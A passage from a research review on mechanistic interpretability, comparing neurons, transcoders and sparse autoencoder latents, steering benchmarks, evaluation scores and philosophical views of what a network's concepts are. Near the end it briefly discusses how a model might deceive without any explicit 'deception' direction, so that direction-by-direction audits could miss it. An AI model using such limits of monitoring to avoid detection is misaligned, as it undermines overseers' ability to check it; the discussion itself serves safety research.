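Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a few neurons can control a behaviour. A sentence that starts with "The parents" should continue with "are", and one that starts with "The parent" should continue with "is". For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated each neuron's influence on such choices, kept the most influential ones as a circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. The score *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong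 one. Then

faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* with every neuron averaged) / (*m* of the whole model − *m* with every neuron averaged)

If the whole model scores 5, the fully averaged model scores 1 and the circuit scores 4.6, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Completeness applies the same formula to the model *without* the circuit, so it should be close to 0.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, which matches circuits built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of the block's output as the neurons. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. Circuits built from the hidden units inside the block were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those coordinates. A better method of estimating influence closed the rest of the gap between neurons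 and SAE latents.

This test counts the units that control a behaviour, which doesn't require a definition of "one concept". Each of the 200 neurons could do other things in other texts. To study what neurons mean, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 influential neurons in the chat version of the model and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The labels are plausible, but the researchers chose these neurons because their labels seemed meaningful.

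### One main job

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

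"One main job" is a generous criterion. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Sorting the neuron's texts by similarity might suggest two jobs, but Cammarata counts them as one job that has expanded. The figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that such choices change the percentage and advises against relying on a single score.

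Cammarata also disputes the classic evidence for superposition from the image classifier InceptionV1. One circuit seemed to store a car detector across several dog neurons, but according to Cammarata nothing later in the network uses that combination. Hardly any neurons in the classifier's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than for unrelated mixtures.

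In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron's functions by its circuits. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how its output affects later ones, whereas PURE, described earlier, used only what leads into a neuron. They then grouped the circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Two texts with different subjects can belong to the same mode, so this criterion too is more lenient than sorting by subject.

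The model tested was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, so the strongest 7.8 per cent were enough to preserve most of its performance.

Tigges and colleagues also tested verbal descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because even a description as broad as "American places" might do well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and put back activations predicted token by token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.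 They still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

### The neuron that adds "John"

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by these inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) also works from inputs, sorting a neuron's activating texts into clusters of similar meaning and describing each cluster separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead look at what the neuron contributes to the output, and find that it adds "John" on both prompts. That word is missing from the existing automatic description of when the neuron activates.

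One view describes what activates a neuron, and the other describes what it outputs. Sorting neurons by output makes them look simpler, partly because each neuron always adds a multiple of the same write vector, however varied the texts that activate one of its poles.

A neuron is polysemantic by output if its output vector contains two unrelated concepts. If one unit of activation raises the score of "John" by 2 and doesn't change the scores of other words, the neuron has one output concept, whatever activates it. If the same unit also raised the score of "tractor" by 2, a prompt about the Gospel that activated the neuron would push the model towards "tractor" as well. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts added at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

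They identified the concepts with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the output, averages this over many positions in texts, and uses the result to translate vectors into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to the average. The lens also looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, so it may miss a second concept that the model cannot express.

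One could also say that the "John" neuron has a single input concept, namely texts in which "John" should come next. Cammarata makes a similar point about the *Titanic* neuron, whose apparently unrelated functions often turn out to be detecting that "boat" comes next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

The appropriate definition depends on the purpose. The label "John" is suitable for predicting what the neuron does to the output, but this neuron alone is not enough to tell whether a text is about hacking or the Bible. Even a clean neuron may not contain a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

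### Copies of neurons in learned dictionaries

If neurons were the wrong units, a trained dictionary should find units other than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to compute a feed-forward block's output from its input. A transcoder latent therefore reads from the block's input and writes to its output, as a neuron does. They counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if its read and write vectors both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with that neuron's.

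Across 13 transcoders, such copies were a minority of the latents but accounted for about half of all latent activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3, their share of activations rose from 58 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 per cent in the 27-billion one.

Copies of neurons also account for much of the agreement between seeds. Two transcoders with 32,000 latents each, trained from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, shared about 9,800 latents, and 7,600 of those were copies. Two with a million latents each shared only 22,000, about as many as the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, and nearly half of the shared latents were copies.

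The same study gives reasons not to rely on neurons alone. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when the examples covered the whole range of activations. Neurons also missed very specific concepts. For 76 per cent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the strongest example for the best transcoder latent contained the phrase, which almost never happened with neurons.

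When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no dedicated "red" neuron. Some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a clean "red" feature. Researchers invented virtual neurons for cases like this, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such combinations.

### Whether networks pack concepts into neurons

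Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) show in *Sparse Transformer* that packing can happen. They trained a small language model on simple stories and made its feed-forward blocks so wide and sparse that individual neurons specialised. When they trained a dense block to imitate a sparse one, the compression produced superposition. Cammarata's smaller image classifiers did not respond this way, perhaps because they could drop fine distinctions, whereas a block trained to imitate another has to reproduce them.

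In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained models near full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons could be good units for what a feed-forward block computes, while the residual stream would still need directions or a dictionary. The argument rests partly on toy models, so it doesn't establish either claim, but it is a reason to test the neurons and the residual stream separately.

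### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the increase in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose:

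| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the finding that 200 neurons control the choice between "is" and "are". Arora and colleagues scored only that choice and held every other neuron at its average, while inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and scored the prediction of every token. The numbers don't show that neurons are polysemantic, since 286,000 neurons could have one job each. But they make it less likely that a large model would be easy to read even if each neuron had one job, because explaining one token in full could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

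The study also casts doubt on how far results from mixture-of-experts models carry over. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. If that expert is counted too, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent, or 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends less on the token itself.

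### Which texts the results cover

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that Goodfire's results depend on the texts. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so a description that works on familiar text may fail where it matters most. The post proposes tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens that trigger odd behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed between datasets shows that the worry is realistic.

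As of early December 2026, Goodfire had not replied under this post or the one by inneratom-ai. Its existing results are only a partial answer to the objection. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions work on some new texts. Judging a neuron by its output also helps, because the write vector is the same for every dataset. But the 1 per cent figure comes from sampled cases, and a jailbreak might activate neurons in combinations that the sample lacks.

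### Neurons as a baseline

A real neuron has a fixed read vector for each pole and a fixed write vector. Finding them takes no labels, training or random seed, so the neuron can serve as a baseline for every kind of virtual neuron. A probe's weights can be compared with the neuron's read vector, a steering vector with its write vector, and an SAE latent with both, if they all refer to the same place in the network. Because a gated neuron multiplies two readings, its read vector is an approximation that holds best at strong activations.

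Arora and colleagues want every new dictionary method to include a comparison with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend counting positive and negative activations separately and keeping about 64 of the strongest activations per token. The setup can change the result of the comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, the strongest neurons alone reproduced the model's predictions worse than transcoders did. Training one linear map to correct the block's output made the neurons better than the transcoders at reproducing predictions, although they still reconstructed that output less accurately.

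The model's own neurons also serve as a baseline for measuring what labels and training add. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. On this evidence, training a virtual neuron is more clearly worthwhile for detection than for steering.

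The comparison also must not be biased against the virtual neuron. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will fit any small set of examples by chance, so a researcher should pick the neuron using one set and test it on another. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and a concept they write there may have no matching neuron, even if every neuron represents only one concept.

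## What happens when methods are scored on the same test

Researchers can score probes, SAE latents and neurons on the same test. To design the test, they must first decide what the concept is and what a method should be able to do with it, and these decisions can determine which method scores highest.

### AxBench

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that specifies each concept by a short description in words. The 500 descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for SAE latents, so every concept already has a latent that supposedly represents it. *AxBench* compares about a dozen methods on two tasks, at two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

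For the detection task, a language model writes texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, some of which use a related word in a different sense. Each method gives every text a number. A method's score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher number than a randomly chosen text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

For the steering task, each method tries to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (*C*), follows the instruction (*I*) and is fluent (*F*). The score is the harmonic mean,

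score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Two answers from a later study, by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show what this rewards. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with a latent for alcohol answered correctly and added a warning about drinking. With *C* = 2, *I* = 2 and *F* = 1, it scored 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a latent for China described Beijing. It got full marks for the concept but none for following the instruction, so it scored zero.

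The table below gives averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction for both tasks. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning. The bag of words is a classifier that uses only word counts, not the network's activations. One of the two SAE methods uses the latent whose label supplied the concept, and the other uses the latent that best separates labelled training texts.

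| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent picked with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent picked by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

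The probe and the difference of means score almost the same on detection, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. This is what one would expect if the probe is a read vector and the difference of means is a write vector. Similarly, in the two SAE rows, using labelled texts to pick the latent raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but does not improve steering.

A bag of words, which only counts words, scores 0.914 on the detection task, so a score of 0.94 there is little evidence of how the network represents the concept. Prompting easily scores best on the steering task, but it doesn't identify anything in activation space, so its score shows how well one can control the model rather than where a concept is.

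### Can SAEs steer after all?

Latents that respond to a concept rarely promote it, so in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) select latents by their effect on the model's output. They compare a latent's atom with the model's output vectors to find the words it promotes most. The latent's output score measures how probable those words become when the latent is amplified after the neutral phrase "In my experience,". A latent that was active on the word "primary" had an output score of 0.000005, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". One that promoted "hair" scored 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

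On AxBench's concepts, they obtained these steering scores for Gemma-2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The improvement is large, but selection explains only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain was present before Arad and colleagues filtered out any latents, so that portion must come from other differences in procedure. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while LoRA's average covers all 500 concepts.

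*From Input to Output* (2026) addresses this second problem by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts kept and comparing the areas under the curves. The paper's own filter is a language model that reads descriptions of both what activates a latent and what the latent does. In Gemma-2 2B, this filter scored 23.2 per cent above the unfiltered score of 0.140 and 30.5 per cent above the output-score filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter, so its success in the 9B model may not carry over.

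Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the concepts, using tags like "baseball" that people attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how often each latent was active in each post, matched latents to tags with a version of F1, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a mild output-score filter. They then steered Gemma-2 9B at layers 17 and 32, tuning the strength separately for each latent.

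For several forums, the latents scored about 0.6 on steering, close to LoRA's score in AxBench. Prompting also improved with the new tags and still scored higher. The same procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

The study's title states that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the evidence is indirect. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's own concepts and layers, not from the tags, which may be easier. The only baseline Jørgensen and Hansen ran on the tags was prompting, and it outperformed the SAEs. Their best evidence is a control in which they gave the selected latents their old Neuronpedia labels. These latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even without the output-score filter, so the simpler tags cannot be the whole explanation.

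This success seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents by when they activate did not help steering. The results may differ because AxBench required a latent for every concept on its list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag without a good match. If so, some SAE latents are good steering vectors, but an SAE does not reliably contain one for a concept chosen in advance.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it. Latents whose directions are close to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so the paper recommends including these neighbours, which may be fragments of one concept.

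An SAE can also be used as part of another method. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep only the latents that differ most between examples with and without a concept, then compute a steering vector from what remains. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 latents kept, this improved difference-of-means vectors for five of six concepts but made probe vectors worse for five of six. With 50 prompts per concept, most of these changes amounted to three answers or fewer.

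### Readable latents and useful latents

The choice of test would matter less if the latents that people can describe were also the ones that steer well. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five types on three language models. They ranked the SAEs once by AxBench's steering score and once by how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a description of it.

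Wang and colleagues ranked sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how readable their latents are and by how well they steer the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the two rankings agree on which of two SAEs is better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared for the densest. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was about the next word. These latents steered much better, but when only they were used, the correlation between the two rankings fell to about zero. The SAE with the most readable latents is therefore not necessarily the best one for steering.

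Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, defended benchmarks on a Stanford web page in 2026. Potts argues that without them, it is hard for new ideas from outside the popular research groups to get attention, but acknowledges that they can also lead people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones. Potts also estimates that training Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs used in most of these tests, cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing, and considers it cheaper in many ways to train thousands of small supervised models. The savings matter more to someone who already has a list of concepts than to someone who wants to discover unlisted ones, a task AxBench doesn't test.

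### Scores that cannot tell a good label from a bad one

Testing against labels also requires a formula for comparing a unit's activity with the labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks 18 such formulas with two simple tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept's label to random inputs until the number of labeled inputs doubles, which makes the concept too broad. If the original labels fitted the unit, a usable formula should give a lower score in both cases.

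Suppose that 10 of 10,000 texts are about falconry and that a unit is active on exactly those 10. With five of the labels removed, the unit and the labels still agree on 9,995 texts, so accuracy is 0.9995. F1 is 2 × 5 / (10 + 5) = 0.67. The other scores can be worked out in the same way:

| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
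| Share of active texts that have the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUROC of the unit's activity | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because almost all the texts are inactive and unlabelled either way. Researchers measure the second row when they show people a unit's most active inputs and ask whether a label fits. This measure cannot detect a label that is too broad, since "bird" fits every falconry text as well as "falconry" does.

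*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on idealised units. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in each test. Five scores passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the overlap of the two sets divided by their union) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Accuracy fell for only 24 per cent of real units when half the labels were missing and for 70 per cent when there were extra labels. The difference in average activation with and without the concept failed the missing-labels test. But correlation failed the extra-labels test when half the sample consisted of the unit's most active inputs, a common shortcut in work on language models.

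Passing is a minimum requirement. In a further check on units whose correct concept was known, mostly from classifiers' final layers, correlation separated correct labels from incorrect ones better than any other score. Cosine similarity came second, but its drawback is that it depends on the unit's average activation.

AUROC is misleading mostly when a concept is rare, so it is less misleading in AxBench, where texts with the concept are common. But an AxBench result can mislead when applied to ordinary text, where the concept may be rare. A detector that flags nine in ten texts with the concept and one in ten without it has an F1 of 0.9 if both kinds are equally common. Among the 10,000 texts with 10 about falconry, it would flag 9 correctly and 999 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.02.

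### Random networks

Even a sound score needs a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how well SAEs score on a network that has learned nothing. They trained Top-K SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of the same models. They replaced all the weights in some versions with random numbers of the same average size and spread, kept the trained word embeddings in another, and used the model's weights from before training in another. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated.

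A language model described each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the latent. Latents from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained networks, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too.

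A random network can do this well because it still gives the same word a similar activation vector each time. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a single word, and "active on this word" is an accurate description of that latent. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, latents were active on a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words.

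Whether the latents from random networks are false positives depends on the definition of a concept. A latent for one word counts if a concept is a set of inputs, but not if a concept must be something the network has learned to use. Heap and colleagues do not argue that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and they cite work on chess models in which SAEs recovered much more structure from trained networks. Their result shows that a good average description score is not enough to establish that an SAE has found more in a trained model than it would in a random one.

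### Random directions

A random direction is a baseline that is easier to produce, and researchers already use it to test CAVs and steering vectors. Random baselines can be hard to beat. For example, untrained SAEs beat trained ones on cone coverage. In a related check, Arad and colleagues kept random groups of latents instead of those with high output scores, and steering did not improve.

The random baseline needs as many attempts as the method it is compared with. Suppose a researcher has 10 texts with a concept and 10 without, and searches 16,000 latents for the best match. If every latent were a coin flip on each text, the chance of agreeing with at least 18 of the 20 labels would be

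(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

so about three of the 16,000 would do so by luck. A single random direction would almost never match that, which would make the best latent look far more impressive than it is. The fair comparison is with the best of 16,000 random directions.

### Raw neurons and the separability score

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE latents with the network's own units, using a concept-separability score. It asks how different a unit's activation values are for different concepts, for example news about sport and news about business. For *k* concepts with activation distributions *P*₁ to *P*ₖ and average distribution *M*, the score is

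√[(*H*(*M*) − average of *H*(*P*ᵢ)) / log₂ *k*]

where *H* is the entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a unit is high for 80 per cent of sport texts and 20 per cent of business texts, and low otherwise, *H*(*M*) is 1 and each *H*(*P*ᵢ) is 0.72, so the score is √0.28 = 0.53.

In Gemma-2 2B, the averages over all units were:

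| Labels | Raw units | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher in every comparison, but two choices favour them. The raw units are coordinates of the residual stream, not the feed-forward neurons that did so well in the circuit comparisons. Fereidouni and colleagues also give a unit a score of 1 whenever all its activity comes from a single concept, so a latent that is active on only one text automatically scores 1. Larger SAEs may well have more of these rare latents, so part of their lead could come from rarity rather than from cleaner concepts.

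Their second test is more convincing because it intervenes. They suppressed one concept at a time and measured how much more accuracy fell for that concept than for the others. When they weakened each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept, the SAEs were more selective than the raw units in 38 of 40 comparisons. For news topics, the difference in accuracy loss was 0.35 with raw units and 0.60 with the larger SAE. When they switched the most active units off completely, the SAEs were more selective in only 19 of 40 comparisons. The latents evidently still carried information about other concepts, which only the gentler method preserved.

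### The definition behind each test

Most of these tests assume one of four definitions of a concept. The exceptions, cone coverage and agreement between seeds, compare vectors with other vectors.

| What the test takes a concept to be | Tests | Methods it favours | Methods at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of labelled inputs | AxBench detection, F1, correlation, separability | Probes, differences of means and other methods that learn from the labels | SAEs, which are trained without the labels; steering vectors, which are not meant to detect anything |
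| An effect on the output | AxBench steering, concept suppression, interchange interventions | Fine-tuning, prompting where the test allows it, and directions trained or selected for their effect | Probes, and latents selected only by what activates them |
| A part of a reconstruction | Reconstruction error, change in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations | PCA for a fixed number of directions, SAEs for a fixed number of active latents | Probes and CAVs, which do not reconstruct anything |
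| Something people can describe | Predicting a unit's activity from a description | Narrow latents, including single-word latents from random networks | Units that are active in varied contexts, and steering vectors |

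## Whether concepts belong to the model or to its interpreters

When researchers choose a test for concepts, they also choose a definition of a concept. Realists believe that a network has definite concepts of its own, which researchers can discover. If they are right, some of the definitions in use must be wrong, and methods can be ranked by how many of the real concepts they find. Pluralists believe that several sets of concepts can describe one network correctly, and that the choice between them depends partly on what the researcher wants to know.

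### What a larger network would dedicate a neuron to

In the best-known realist definition, which Elhage and colleagues preferred in 2022, a "feature" is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This excludes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", which would count if any function of the input did. Unlike a definition limited to properties that people understand, it allows concepts such as a chemical structure unknown to chemists that a protein-folding network might rely on. It also fits well with superposition, since a polysemantic neuron can be seen as representing several concepts that a larger network would give separate neurons.

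Critics object that the definition is circular. To predict which properties a larger network would dedicate neurons to, one already has to know which properties are natural units for a network. Training larger networks to find out doesn't fully solve the problem, because the definition doesn't specify how large the network must be. A layer with enough neurons could dedicate one to every training example, which would make the "concepts" a list of the training data. Even below that size, the concepts can change as the network grows. Cammarata's smaller image classifiers, for instance, had neurons for broader categories than the larger ones did.

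### The argument from success

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give another argument for realism, one that doesn't depend on neurons. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Nobody can see an electron, but theories that include electrons make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Trained networks also make accurate predictions about new inputs. They conclude that a network's activations probably correspond to real things in the world, and that its behaviour has a single ideal explanation in terms of what it has learned.

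They then apply the argument to researchers' own explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations pass certain causal tests, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ideal one. The tests come from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who gives three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a property such as "written in French":

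- Information: a probe can predict from the activations whether the text is French.
- Use: removing this information makes the model worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: inserting the information into an English text makes the model more likely to treat the text as French.

The last condition reflects the idea that a state can represent something only if it can also be wrong about it.

The argument makes a stronger case that networks capture something real than that there is only one correct way to divide it into concepts. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), opens with an example that challenges the second claim. Two research groups had proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, trained on an algorithmic task, yet both explanations seemed valid.

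Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with criteria for choosing between explanations. For example, a good explanation should be simple, predict new data, and be hard to adjust when the data contradict it. But they list three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, so realists still have to choose a standard.

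Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about what is in the network, but they don't think one explanation is best for every purpose. They accept that explanations depend partly on the interpreter's assumptions and goals. Anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that concepts are sparse and linear, and someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it.

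### The strong feature hypothesis

Some work on SAEs seems to rely on a more ambitious kind of realism, which critics named the strong feature hypothesis in 2024. It assumes that everything a network represents is a direction (the strong linear representation hypothesis) and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the network completely, and a safety team could check the list for anything dangerous.

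The critics accept that many concepts are directions, but doubt that a list of concepts could be complete, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of many breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog".

A variable can also have a clear role in a computation without corresponding to anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. If a network had a similar counter, a researcher would probably have to study the rest of the computation, not just the texts that activate the counter, to discover what it does.

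The meaning of a direction may also depend on where the network uses it. In small Pythia models, some SAE latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the texts that activated these latents most strongly suggested a more specific role. A single label for the whole dataset would miss one of these roles.

The most serious objection for safety is that a system can act on something without representing it explicitly, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett emphasised. A chess program that picks a move after searching many moves ahead must record which move it chose, but it may have no variable for the reason. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to spread its genes, although nothing inside it represents that goal. If a network could deceive people without having a direction for deception, checking every direction would not show that it was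 safe.

These objections identify possible problems without showing how common they are. The recent evidence that most neurons have one main function supports part of the strong hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out behaviour without an explicit representation. Many uses of interpretability need only the weaker claim that some important concepts are directions. That claim is enough to justify looking for signs of deception, but not to prove that there is none.

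### Red eggs and blue cubes

Pluralists argue that even a network with a simple structure can have several correct descriptions. Suppose a model sorts objects into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes, and a researcher studies it with 20 images. In one layer, the first number is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. A red egg is therefore (1, 1) and a blue cube is (−1, −1). The next layer uses both numbers to choose a word.

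An SAE with two latents could have one for "red" and one for "egg", while an SAE with four could have one for each type of object. Both can reconstruct the four vectors perfectly, but the four-latent SAE has a lower sparsity penalty. The earlier latents for combinations such as "blue square" lower the penalty in the same way.

Real images of red eggs also differ slightly. Suppose a furry red egg has the activation vector (1.1, 0.9). To reconstruct it exactly, the four-latent SAE needs coefficients that add up to 1.56, while a single atom pointing in that vector's direction needs only 1.42. An SAE with 20 latents could have a separate atom for each image. Making the SAE wider can therefore change its concepts from two properties to four types of object, and then to 20 memorised images, even though the network stays the same.

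Each description has its uses. If the network treats all objects of the same type alike, a researcher can test four cases instead of every image, much as software testers do. Memorised examples are the right units for facts that follow no rule, such as celebrities' birth dates. The two properties are the most useful for predicting what happens with new objects, which cannot be predicted from a list of 20 images. Changing blue to red moves the activation vector by (2, 0) for both eggs and cubes, a pattern that a list of four types does not make explicit.

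Realists can reply that only the two properties are variables in the network's own computation, since the next layer uses them separately. This seems right for the example, where we know how the network works. Establishing which variables the computation uses is much harder in real networks.

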